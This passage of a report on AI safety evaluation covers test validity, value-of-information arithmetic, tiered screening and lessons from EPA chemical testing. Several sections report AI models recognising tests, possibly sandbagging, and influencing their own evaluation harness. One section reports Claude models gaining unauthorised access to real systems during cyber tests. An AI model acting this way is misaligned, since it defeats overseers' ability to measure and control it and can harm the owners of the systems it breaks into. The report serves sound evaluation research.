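None of this helps if the test measures the wrong thing. With 10,000 multiple-choice questions on network security, the margin of error would be about one point, and the score might still not show whether a model can break into a network. The last check is therefore to predict a result outside the test and see whether the prediction comes true. The company could test three older models, predict which of them would help attackers most in a supervised exercise on a real office network, and then run the exercise. (A later section covers how to compare cheap tests with costly studies of people.)

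Simulated people are a common reason such predictions fail. Caban describes a study that compared AI-simulated customers with real ones in four countries. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers also made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Graders could agree on every conversation and still miss this problem.

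A test can rank models correctly even if it doesn't predict how often a behaviour occurs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they are being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. A company could reasonably use such a test to choose between two versions of a model, but not to show that misbehaviour occurs in fewer than 1% of real cases.

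Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative beyond the specific settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Developers can at least compare older models' test results with records of how those models behaved after release. But they have no such records for a new model, and rare disasters may never appear in the records they do have.

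### Models that recognise a test, and the price of realism

OpenAI's finding about warnings shows that a model that recognises a test does not always behave better than usual. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises Anthropic's 2026 risk report, in which the company warns that a model might also sandbag, hiding its abilities to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring. Anthropic accepts in the report that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

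A model that can spot a test and adjust its behaviour weakens clean results in particular, because it lowers the test's sensitivity by an unknown amount. Redwood Research argues that a good alignment assessment should reassure people only if it would reliably have detected misalignment, and that requires high sensitivity.

Evaluators can start by measuring whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do so. Anthropic also uses tools that read a model's internal states. On its measure, awareness of a test shaped some concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for giving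 little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without this information, readers can't tell whether to raise or lower their estimate of the risk. One way to measure the effect is to run more and less realistic versions of the same situation and compare how often the model misbehaves.

OpenAI warns that a test setting that seemed real to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, so developers have to keep improving their tests and checking that the results still match real use.

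More realistic tests can also cause damage outside the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, tested without their usual cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In a separate UK AI Security Institute test, evaluators deliberately gave a model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online.

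Ryan reports that by November, Anthropic had temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access and had added live monitoring to web-search tests that still need that access. This makes testing safer but some risks harder to study. A model attacking the simulated office network may try to download a tool or look up a software flaw. Without internet access, it could score lower and detect that the office is fake. The company could put copies of real websites inside the closed network, but it would have to pay people to keep them convincing, because even small inconsistencies in simulated responses can reveal that the network is a test.

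## Working out what a more rigorous evaluation is worth

The checks described in the previous section can take months, so someone has to decide which are worth doing. The standard method for this in decision theory is value-of-information analysis, which Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer, Ronald Howard and others developed in the 1960s. Its basic rule is that a test is worth something only if at least one possible result would change the decision. If a company will add safeguards to its model whatever the test shows, the test is worth nothing to the company, however rigorous it is.

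### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release a model that may be dangerous. If the model is dangerous and the company releases it without extra safeguards, the harm will cost 1,000. The safeguards cost 20 and prevent all of the harm. The numbers are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars.

If the probability that the model is dangerous is *p*, releasing it without safeguards costs 1,000*p* on average. Adding safeguards costs 20 either way. The two are equal when

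*p* = 20 / 1,000 = 2%

The action threshold is the cost of the safeguards divided by the harm they prevent, which here is 20 / 1,000, or 2%. If the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2%, the company should add safeguards. The threshold is low because wrongly clearing a dangerous model causes 1,000 in harm, while wrongly flagging a harmless one wastes only 20 on safeguards. If the safeguards prevented only half the harm, the threshold would be 20 / 500, or 4%.

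Suppose the company puts the probability at 10% before any testing, an estimate called the prior. Since this is above the threshold, the company's default is to add safeguards and pay 20.

A perfect test would let the company skip the safeguards whenever the model was harmless. It would then pay 20 only a tenth of the time, or 2 on average, so the value of perfect information is 20 − 2 = 18. No real test can be worth more than 18, so the company should turn down any that costs more.

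Real tests make mistakes. To see what they are worth, imagine 1,000 models like this one, of which 100 are dangerous.

A rough test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%. It clears 630 of the 900 harmless models and 20 of the 100 dangerous ones, so 3.1% of the cleared models are dangerous. That is still above 2%, so the company should add safeguards even after a clean result. It would have added them without the test, so the test is worth nothing. Acting on its clean results would lose money, because the company would save 13,000 on safeguards but suffer 20,000 in harm.

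A rigorous test has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 90%. It clears 810 harmless models and only 2 dangerous ones, so a model that passes has about a 0.25% chance of being dangerous, and the company can skip the safeguards. Over the 1,000 models, the company saves 16,240 on safeguards and suffers 2,000 in harm. The difference is 14,240, or 14.2 per model.

A third test is quick but has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity. It clears 630 harmless models and 5 dangerous ones, which makes it worth 7.7 per model by the same calculation. If this test and the rigorous one both give immediate answers, the rigorous one is the better choice as long as it costs less than 6.5 more per model.

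The value of each test depends heavily on the prior:

| Test | Value at a 1% prior | At 2% | At 10% | Priors at which it is worth anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough (80%, 70%) | 1.9 | 9.8 | 0 | 0.8% to 6.7% |
| Quick and sensitive (95%, 70%) | 3.4 | 12.7 | 7.7 | 0.6% to 22% |
| Rigorous (98%, 90%) | 7.6 | 17.2 | 14.2 | 0.2% to 48% |
| Perfect | 9.8 | 19.6 | 18 | Anything between 0% and 100% |

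Every test in the table is worth the most at a prior of 2%, where the company has no reason to prefer either option. The further the prior is from that threshold, the stronger the evidence has to be to change the decision.

### Why a rough test can raise an alarm but seldom clear a model

At a 10% prior, reducing the rough test's false alarms would not make it good enough to clear a model. Even if it never flagged a harmless model, it would clear 20 dangerous models along with all 900 harmless ones, and 20 out of 920 is 2.2%, which is still too high. The test has to miss fewer of the dangerous models, and with a specificity of 70% that requires a sensitivity above about 87%.

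At a 1% prior, the company's default is instead to release the model without safeguards, because that costs 10 on average and safeguards cost 20. Now only 10 of the 1,000 models are dangerous. The rough test flags 8 of them, along with 297 harmless ones. Adding safeguards to all 305 flagged models costs 6,100 and prevents 8,000 in harm, so the test is worth 1.9 per model tested, even though only 2.6% of the models it flags are dangerous.

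A rough test can therefore be useful for finding a reason to add safeguards to a model that the company would otherwise release without them. It can seldom justify removing safeguards when the potential harm is large, because the harm from the few dangerous models it misses outweighs the savings from removing safeguards on the rest.

The same numbers help with the choice between broad and deep testing. At a 1% prior, the rigorous test is worth 7.6 and the rough one 1.9, about a quarter as much. Suppose a rigorous test of one risk costs as much as rough tests of five, and each of the five risks has a 1% prior and its own safeguards. The five rough tests are then worth 9.5 in total, more than the single rigorous test. If a rigorous test costs only three times as much as a rough one, it is the better choice, because three rough tests are worth only 5.7. At a 10% prior, rough tests are worth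 nothing, however many are run. Evaluators who can't test everything rigorously should therefore spread their rough tests over the less likely risks and save the rigorous ones for the more likely ones.

This assumes separate safeguards for each risk. If one set costing 20 protected against all five, the expected harm of 50 would already justify it, and testing would be worth much less. The decision would change only if all five rough tests came back clean, which would happen about 16% of the time, and the five tests together would be worth 0.9. A rigorous test of one risk would be worth nothing, since the other four risks would still justify the safeguards.

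### What waiting costs

So far every test has given its answer at once. Now suppose that the company will use the model for 12 months before replacing it, and that costs and harms accrue evenly over the year. While the rigorous test runs, the company sells the model with safeguards. It can benefit from the result only in the months that remain. If the test takes *t* months, its value is

14.2 × (12 − *t*) / 12

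The quick test is worth 7.7 if its answer arrives on the first day. The rigorous test's value falls to 7.7 when *t* is about 5.5 months, and if *t* is longer, the company would do better with the quick test.

Five and a half months is far longer than the days or weeks that evaluators usually get. A rigorous test that took one month would still be worth about 13. In this example, the loss from waiting is a poor reason to give evaluators a week instead of a month.

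But the result depends on what happens to the model while the test is under way. Suppose instead that no safeguards exist and that a rule keeps the model off the market until it passes a test. Using the model is worth 120 over the year. An immediate quick test yields 71.2 on average and an immediate rigorous one 95.4, after allowing for the dangerous models that each test misses. Each day of waiting now loses a day of use, and the rigorous test loses its advantage after about three months. A five-day delay, as in an earlier section's example of a late discovery, would reduce the value by about 1.3, which is a small loss if those days are enough to turn a quick test into a rigorous one.

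The worst arrangement is to sell the model without safeguards until the result arrives, although the prior of 10% already justifies them.

| What happens while the rigorous test runs | The quick test becomes the better choice after about |
|---|---|
| The company sells the model with safeguards | 5.5 months |
| Nobody can use the model | 3 months |
| The company sells the model without safeguards | 25 days |

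Evaluators and developers should therefore settle what protection the public has during a test before they argue about how long the test may take. The next section discusses another option, in which a company runs the quick test now and the rigorous one later.

### The closest real applications

Nobody seems to have published a full analysis of this kind for the release of an AI model, but toxicologists have done several for chemicals. They face a similar problem, because they have far more chemicals than they can test thoroughly and the thorough tests are slow. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's draft *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023), only about 15% of the chemicals in American commerce have been through traditional tests of repeated exposure.

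The standard test of whether a chemical causes cancer is the lifetime rodent bioassay, in which researchers expose rats or mice to the chemical for most of their lives. *Recommended approaches in the application of toxicogenomics to derive points of departure* gives the US National Toxicology Program's estimate that one study uses 860 animals, costs $2–4 million and takes five years. The programme has averaged only about 12 of these studies a year.

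In 1988 Lester Lave and colleagues asked whether the rodent bioassay was worth its cost. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) describes their analysis, which used a two-by-two table. A chemical either causes cancer in people or does not, and the test comes out either positive or negative, which gives the same four outcomes as the AI example above. Lave's team compared testing with not testing and found that the bioassay was not cost-effective for most chemicals.

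That analysis compared a slow test with no test, whereas Hagiwara and colleagues built a framework for choosing between a fast test and a slow one. They tried it on two hypothetical tests. The fast one takes a year and costs $5,000, and the slow one takes five years and costs $5 million. Regulators start with an estimate of the chemical's toxicity that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The fast test narrows that uncertainty to four orders of magnitude and the slow one to two. The chemical reaches 350 million people, and the framework adds up costs over 20 years, discounting future ones by 5% a year.

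The value of each test has three parts:

net benefit = value of the information if it arrived at once − cost of delay − cost of the test

One of the paper's two imaginary regulators weighs the cost of controlling a chemical against the harm to health. In one case, the chemical can kill and its toxicity is uncertain across seven orders of magnitude. If both tests gave results immediately, the slow test would be worth $11.3 billion and the fast test $9.8 billion. But five years of delay cost $13.5 billion, which makes the slow test about $2.3 billion worse than no test. The fast test loses only $2.9 billion to delay, so it is about $7 billion better than no test.

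The other regulator acts only when it is confident that the risk exceeds a set level. For this regulator, the fast test left the decision open 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the slow test. The fast test was still worth more because it identified the most dangerous chemicals four years earlier.

The slow test does better when regulators know more to begin with:

| Regulator | Initial uncertainty about toxicity | Net benefit of the fast test, $ million | Net benefit of the slow test, $ million |
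|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs costs against benefits | Seven orders of magnitude | 6,958 | −2,268 |
| Weighs costs against benefits | Five orders of magnitude | 646 | 696 |
| Acts only above a set risk | Seven orders of magnitude | 28,855 | 23,105 |
| Acts only above a set risk | Five orders of magnitude | 168 | 1,416 |

A test that narrows uncertainty from five orders of magnitude to four adds little. Hagiwara and colleagues also analyzed a non-fatal illness and a case where people's exposure to the chemical was uncertain, making 12 combinations in all. The slow test had the higher net benefit in five of them. The fast test had the higher return per dollar spent on testing in all 12, which is unsurprising because it costs a thousandth as much.

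Return per dollar is the better measure for an agency with a fixed budget and thousands of untested chemicals, since money saved on testing one chemical can pay for testing another. A company deciding about a single AI model should look at net benefit. A cheaper test may have a higher return per dollar, but the $5 million it saves may not make up for a worse decision about the model.

A related framework, *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*, separates the benefit of cheaper tests from that of faster ones. Making a test five times cheaper consistently brought a fivefold benefit, because a testing programme could then cover more chemicals. Making it five times faster brought a benefit many times larger when the time horizon was short, as it is for AI models, which developers often replace within a year or so.

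### The EPA's case study

The EPA then applied Hagiwara's framework to two real tests. The faster one is a five-day rat study that measures changes in gene activity across at least 12 tissues and uses them to estimate a safe daily dose for people. The slower one is a two-year rodent study followed by a traditional assessment. *The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP)* (Harrill, 2024) estimates that the faster process takes under a year and costs about $200,000, while the slower one takes eight years and costs about $4 million.

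The EPA compared the two processes in 306 scenarios, which varied the number of people exposed, the seriousness of the illness, the cost of controls and other conditions. For a regulator that weighs costs against benefits, the fast process was better in 81% of scenarios and neither was better in the rest. For a regulator that acts when risk exceeds a set level, 9% of scenarios needed no test, and the fast process was better in 89% to 99% of the others, depending on the measure.

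These percentages come from the 2023 draft, which the EPA prepared for outside review. The EPA's summary of the finished work, *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*, says more simply that the fast process was preferred in most scenarios. The final report, Devito, Harrill and colleagues' *EPA Value of Information Report* (2024), likewise reports significant health and economic benefits from the more timely process.

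A simple calculation by Harrill explains much of this. If a chemical harms 100,000 people at a cost of $10,000 each per year, five years of exposure cost $5 billion. Ending the exposure after two years would save $3 billion, and the price of either test is tiny by comparison.

The EPA's eight-year figure for the slow process assumed four years for the rodent study and another four for the assessment that follows, which includes literature reviews, peer review and public comment. The fast process saves time partly through a standard template and a shorter review, and an agency could presumably shorten the slow process in some of the same ways. A fairer comparison of the two scientific methods would assume the same assessment procedure for both.

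In the *Report of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Board of Scientific Counselors* (2024), a panel of outside experts found the general approach scientifically sound. But the panel thought the assumed costs and times largely determined the results, and asked the EPA to vary them further. It also wanted a better justification for the assumption that regulation would cut exposure by 90%. The panel warned against using the study to justify dropping traditional assessments in other contexts. The study covered chemicals with no earlier data, and prior knowledge about a particular chemical could favour the slow process.

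### What carries over to AI

The chemical studies apply best to AI models already in use, including models that a company's own staff use with few restrictions. In both frameworks, people remain exposed to the chemical until the test is finished and the regulator has acted. This is like selling an AI model without safeguards during the test, the arrangement in which the quick test won after only 25 days. A company that holds its model back or adds temporary safeguards loses much less by waiting, so the chemical studies alone don't show that fast AI tests are better.

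The EPA also had better data than any AI evaluator has. It based its prior on toxicity estimates for 608 chemicals. It could estimate the error of the fast test because some chemicals had been through both kinds of study. Harrill reports a correlation of 0.91 between the results of the two kinds in one such comparison. AI evaluators have no comparable collection of models with known dangers.

Where no earlier risk estimate exists to serve as the prior, Mougan and colleagues suggest starting from early indicators such as the model's training data, how the developer built it and how many people will use it. These can rank models by likely risk, but they do not yield a number like 10%. A company may not need an exact number, though. In the worked example, the rigorous test is the most valuable of the three imperfect tests at priors of 1%, 2% and 10%, and it has some value at any prior from 0.2%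 to 48%. Experts with priors of 1% and 10% could therefore agree to run it, though they would disagree about the rough test, which is worth 1.9 at the lower prior and nothing at the higher one.

To measure a test's sensitivity, evaluators need dangerous models to try it on. They can make stand-ins, like the ten altered models that Bloom's developers used. Bloom detected nine, but with so small a sample its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. That range includes the sensitivities of both the rough test and the rigorous one. A test would have to catch 59 dangerous models out of 59 for evaluators to be reasonably confident that its sensitivity is at least 95%.

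People's estimates of the harm from advanced AI differ by much more than a factor of ten, and the estimate used can determine whether a test is worth anything. If the harm in the example were 500 instead of 1,000, the action threshold would be 4%, and the rough test, which is worth nothing at 1,000, would be worth 3 at a 10% prior. If the harm were 10,000, the threshold would be 0.2%. A clean result from the rigorous test leaves a probability of 0.25%, which is still above that threshold, so the company should add safeguards whatever the result, and even the rigorous test would be worth nothing. Two people who argue about whether a test is good enough may be disagreeing about how bad the harm would be.

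They may also disagree about whose harm counts. A company that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm would set the threshold at 20%. With a 10% prior, it would by default release the model without safeguards, while the public would want them. This is one reason to have someone outside the company set the threshold.

Testing can still be useful when the harm is large. A test that can't change whether the company adds safeguards may still change which safeguards it chooses, or whether it releases the model. The EPA's framework assigns no value to the reassurance of learning that a chemical is safe when this leads to no new action, because economists have not agreed on how to price that reassurance. Some of the value of testing an AI model may come from similar reassurance.

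**Correlated errors.** Repeating a rough test could be a cheap substitute for a rigorous one if the two rough tests make their mistakes independently. In the example, only 4 of the 100 dangerous models would then pass both, along with 441 harmless ones. A model that passed both would have a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, which is low enough to clear it, and the pair of tests would be worth 4.9 before subtracting their cost.

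But tests often share a weakness. Both might use the same clumsy tools, or the model might recognise both as tests. Suppose the second test misses half of the 20 dangerous models that passed the first. Then 10 dangerous models pass both, the probability after two clean results is 2.2%, and the pair is worth nothing. Nobody knows how strongly errors in real AI tests are correlated, so a company that counts several similar tests as independent evidence may be badly overconfident. A second test that works differently is usually worth more than a second run of the first.

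**Harm from the test itself.** In *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024) propose judging an evaluation by its information gain minus its ethical harm and its cost. Their examples include Tesla's testing of self-driving cars on public roads in California, which critics have blamed for crashes. Evaluators have to forecast all three quantities before running the test. If a realistic cyber test had a 1% chance of causing damage worth 500, they would subtract 5 from its value. In the worked example, that would remove most of the rigorous test's advantage over the quick one.

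Announcing a test doesn't change how toxic a chemical is, but it can lead a developer to change its model. A developer that expects a rigorous evaluation may remove a dangerous ability beforehand, in which case the test has prevented harm even if no model ever fails it. The standard calculation of a test's value leaves out this benefit because it counts only decisions made after the result.

Developers can also reduce a test's value by retaking it. Suppose a developer whose model fails the quick test may make small changes and try again, with the same error rates on each attempt. A dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing once but a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. At a 10% prior, the test's value falls from 7.7 to 3.5 with three attempts and to zero with a fourth. A regulator that sees only the final pass can't tell that the model failed earlier. It could ask developers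 to report every attempt and to have any model that failed once pass a different test before release.

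## Screening cheaply first and confirming the doubtful cases

A company that lacks the resources to test every risk rigorously can run a quick test on all of them and save the rigorous test for the cases that remain in doubt. This is called tiered testing, and the quick test is called a screen. Mougan and colleagues suggest it as a way for regulators to avoid demanding too much or too little testing.

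### How the tiers work

Take the simulated office network from earlier sections, which is expensive to run. A company could make it the last tier and proceed as follows:

1. Write an easier version of the task. For example, the evaluators tell the model which machine has the weakness instead of making it search.
2. Choose the score that will lead to further testing, before anyone sees a result.
3. Run the easy version with good tools and prompts.
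4. If the model clearly fails, record the result and stop.
5. If the model reaches the chosen score, or the result is unclear, run a more realistic test with more tools and more time per task.
6. Move to costlier tests until the estimate of the risk is firm enough for a decision.

Stopping after a model fails the screen makes sense only if the screen is easier than the real task. For example, a model that can't break into a machine when someone points out the weakness is unlikely to manage it without the hint. If it succeeds with the hint, evaluators still don't know whether it could succeed alone, so they have to test it further.

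A cheap test isn't always easier than the real task. Mougan and colleagues mention multiple-choice questions as a possible first tier, but a model might fail a quiz on facts that it could look up during a real attack. A safer screen is to give the model the real task with some help, because a model that can do the task alone should also be able to do it with help.

The score that triggers the next tier of testing needs a margin. Suppose older models scored about 70% on the easy tasks by the time they could do the realistic ones. Better tools might add 10 points to a model's score, and scores have risen by up to 15 points between screenings. The company should then set the trigger 25 points lower, at 45%, so that it starts the realistic test before a model is likely to pass it.

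The screen also has to be highly sensitive, because a dangerous case that it clears isn't checked again. If it flags a harmless case, the company has to pay for a second test, but that test can correct the mistake.

### What tiering saves and what it misses

Say a company has 20 risk areas to check and 5% of such areas are dangerous, so it can expect one dangerous area among the 20. A screen costs 1 unit per area and has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. A confirmatory test costs 20 units per area and also has a sensitivity of 95%.

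Running the confirmatory test on all 20 areas costs 400. Screening them all first costs 20. The screen flags the one dangerous area 95% of the time and an average of 3.8 of the 19 harmless ones, so an average of 4.75 areas need the confirmatory test. Testing those costs 95 on average, which brings the total to 115.

Testing in two stages saves resources but misses more dangers than either test would alone, because a danger has to show up in both. If each test detects 95% of dangers and their errors are independent, about 90% of dangers will show up in both (0.95 × 0.95).

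| Procedure | Areas that need the confirmatory test | Total cost | Share of dangers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | 20 | 400 | 95% |
| Screen first (sensitivity 95%, specificity 80%) | 4.75 | 115 | 90% |
| Screen first with a lower trigger (99%, 60%) | 8.6 | 192 | 94% |
| Screen first, but models pass most easy tests (95%, 20%) | 16.15 | 343 | 90% |

Screening first saves 285 but misses an extra 0.0475 dangers on average, so it is the better choice if a missed danger costs less than 285 / 0.0475, or 6,000. This ignores the cost of false alarms in the confirmatory test. With the lower trigger, the company saves less, but the break-even cost of a missed danger rises to about 22,000. A company worried about very large harms should therefore try lowering the trigger before it gives up on screening.

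As models improve, the screen's specificity falls if they pass nearly every easy test, including in areas where they couldn't do the real task. At 20% specificity, shown in the last row of the table, tiering saves only 57 out of 400 and still misses the extra dangers. Once the screen flags more than 19 of the 20 areas, tiering takes more resources than running the full test on every area.

### Three cyber tests as tiers

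Mougan and colleagues illustrate the idea with three existing tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare the tests in words, without prices or scores.

| Test | Realism | Cost | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Low, because the model gets key information about where the flaw is | Low to set up and to run | The model is unlikely to manage the harder real task |
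| BountyBench | Closer to the conditions in which security experts work, with a wider range of tasks | Higher, because evaluators have to set up and coordinate several systems | Which kinds of task the model fails |
| CyberGym | High, with the whole process and a larger, more varied set of flaws | Apparently the highest of the three | How often the model fails, with better statistical support |

A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval at first, then ask for BountyBench or even CyberGym if it sees signs of higher risk. Passing HonestCyberEval is only weak evidence of danger, so it would be a poor reason to restrict a model. None of the three tests covers every kind of cyberattack, and a model that fails all of them could still be dangerous in another way.

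The example quickly became outdated. In February 2026, the month it appeared, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report a company publishes about a new model) that the model had saturated all of Anthropic's current cyber evaluations, including CyberGym. The model scored 66% on CyberGym with one attempt per task. Better models could score higher, so CyberGym may still help to compare models, but a test stops being able to rule out a danger long before scores reach 100%.

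### Lighter tests under the Code of Practice

Measure 1.2 of the European Code includes a version of tiering, in which companies run the "lighter-touch" evaluations described earlier at trigger points. These are occasions for testing, such as a doubling of training compute, rather than scores. Samwald and colleagues also list the computing power a model uses when it runs and the tools and permissions it has, which matter because a model can become more capable without further training.

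A company has to describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of that framework. A worrying result from a light test, monitoring after release, or a serious incident can lead to deeper testing.

Unlike the screen in the worked example, a light test under the Code can't clear a model for sale, because the company must still do a full assessment. It can reuse earlier parts that remain appropriate. The need for a full assessment makes it more reasonable to exempt light tests from the Code's standard of rigor.

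Measure 1.2 does not specify which result must lead to deeper testing, so a company could run a light test every month and decide each time that the score wasn't worrying enough. Writing the score that triggers deeper testing into the framework beforehand would make that harder.

### How companies arrange their tiers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* comes closest to the textbook procedure. It describes "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold"; a model that reaches the threshold may be near a critical level of ability. Google DeepMind (2025) later described a broader assessment that builds on these evaluations. The company looks systematically for risks, analyses the model's abilities and decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable.

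OpenAI combines automated tests with expert-led "deep dives". Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company now improves models more often, sometimes without a major training run, so it needs tests that can keep up. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, notes that OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities. By that reasoning, a single screen that finds nothing shouldn't clear a model unless the trigger for further testing has a generous margin.

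Anthropic often begins by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. When a new model doesn't exceed existing capabilities, Anthropic may skip costly work such as uplift trials because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This follows the basic rule of value-of-information analysis from the previous section.

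The older model's rating can change later. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because it had given the more capable Fable 5 the same rating. In August, after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low. A company that screens by comparison should therefore keep a list of the models whose ratings depend on each reference model, so that it knows which ones to reassess.

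### Screens that no longer rule anything out

Anthropic used to rely on "rule-out" evaluations, early proxies for its capability thresholds. A low score meant a model was safely below the threshold. In the Opus 4.6 card, the company wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out the next thresholds, partly because the model's scores on these tests were high or close to it.

One of the thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had earlier considered too high for an easy rule-out, and Anthropic had no harder tasks ready. Instead, it relied mainly on its impressions of the model's work and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. In one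 automated test, the model had performed more than twice as well with an experimental setup as with the standard one. A survey of 16 of the developer's own employees is some evidence, but it is a weak replacement for a confirmatory test. Anthropic also prepared a report on sabotage risk to the standard required above the threshold, a kind of precaution discussed in a later section.

In biology, Anthropic did run a more expensive test, an expert uplift trial. It found Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor, and the participants' protocols contained critical errors that made them unworkable.

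By September 2026, the biology screening tests could no longer show that a model was below even the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks where the company considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a test of virology knowledge, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the lower threshold and applied the matching protections.

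It judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, partly because the model lacked new ideas and showed poor strategic judgment. A multiple-choice test would barely detect these weaknesses. But the experts who worked with the model disagreed. Two chemistry experts thought its help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. A confirmatory test that depends on a few experts can be expensive and still leave doubt.

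A positive screen can also fail to prompt further testing. In a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. That description of the test's limits is fair, but in tiered testing an inconclusive screen is a reason to run the next test, which here would probably be a study with real people.

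OpenAI's position has changed similarly. In April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework v2* still stated that even its most advanced models weren't capable enough to pose severe biological or cyber risks without safeguards. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would reach the company's highest level of cyber capability.

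Companies can respond by building harder tests or by relying less on clear rule-outs. Anthropic has said it is prioritizing harder cyber evaluations. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of one of its system cards, Anthropic's February 2026 policy also puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. An overall assessment can use more kinds of evidence, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when a model should have failed. In a reaction to the Opus 4.6 card, reproduced in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Peter Wildeford praised Anthropic for disclosing so much but called for harder cyber tests and independent evaluators with real authority.

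### Blind spots common to both tiers

In the previous section, a model had to pass two tests before the company cleared it, so tests with the same weakness gave false confidence. In tiered testing, a clean screen is enough to clear an area, so a shared weakness has a different effect. If the screen and the confirmatory test in the worked example missed exactly the same dangers, tiering would catch 95% of all dangers, as many as running the confirmatory test on every area.

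Shared blind spots make both tests look better than they are. A company would naturally check its screen against its confirmatory test. Suppose both miss the same 30 out of 100 dangers. The two tests then agree in every case, so the company may conclude that its screen misses nothing.

A model that refuses to help with a dangerous task may look incapable of it, both in an automated test and to an expert. Anthropic found this problem in its red-teaming and uplift trials as well as in its automated tests for the lower biology threshold, so it took several scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions.

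Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to fix the systems that were testing it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way, but didn't consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6.

A company can find some of its screen's mistakes by sending a random tenth of the cleared areas to the confirmatory test. In the worked example, this would raise the cost from 115 to about 145. To find dangers that both tests miss, the company needs a test that works differently or evidence from outside the tests, which the next section covers.

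### A warning from the endocrine programme

The US Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program began its first tier of tests long before its second was ready. Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that mimic, block or disturb hormones. In 1996 Congress required the EPA to test all pesticide chemicals for such effects, and an advisory committee recommended two tiers. Tier 1 would identify chemicals that might interact with the oestrogen, androgen or thyroid systems. Tier 2 would establish whether those chemicals did harm, and at what dose.

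The law required validated tests, but when it passed, nobody had validated the ones the programme would use. According to *Failure to Launch* (2022), a history of the programme, the EPA promised in 1999 to validate nine Tier 1 tests within two years. It missed that deadline, agreed to new ones after environmental groups sued, and missed all of those too.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Congress passes the law |
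| 1999 | The legal deadline for starting the programme passes |
| 2008 | The EPA finishes validating the Tier 1 tests, five years after the agreed date |
| 2009 | The EPA publishes its first list of 67 chemicals, which it later cuts to 52 |
| 2015 | The EPA releases the Tier 1 results and recommends Tier 2 tests for 18 of the 52 |
| 2021 | The EPA has ordered no Tier 2 wildlife studies, and has no data yet from the human-health studies it ordered for two pesticides |
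| 2022 | One Tier 2 test on mammals, due in 2004, still lacks validation |

The delays also had non-scientific causes. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA’s Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021) attributes them to a lack of support from earlier leaders. One employee reported instructions to treat the programme as if it had lost its budget, although Congress was still funding it. In 2021 the programme had $7.5 million, enough to support at least seven full-time staff, but it had only about four. It had not published a strategic plan since 2014. Environmental Protection Network (2021), a group of former EPA staff, dates the pause to late 2015. The EPA had already completed three guidelines for Tier 2 tests by then, so at least part of the second tier was available.

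As of 2022, the programme had not identified any pesticide as an endocrine disruptor. The EPA did regulate 79 of 1,095 pesticides for endocrine effects between 1999 and 2009 through its ordinary reviews, but the special programme added little to those reviews.

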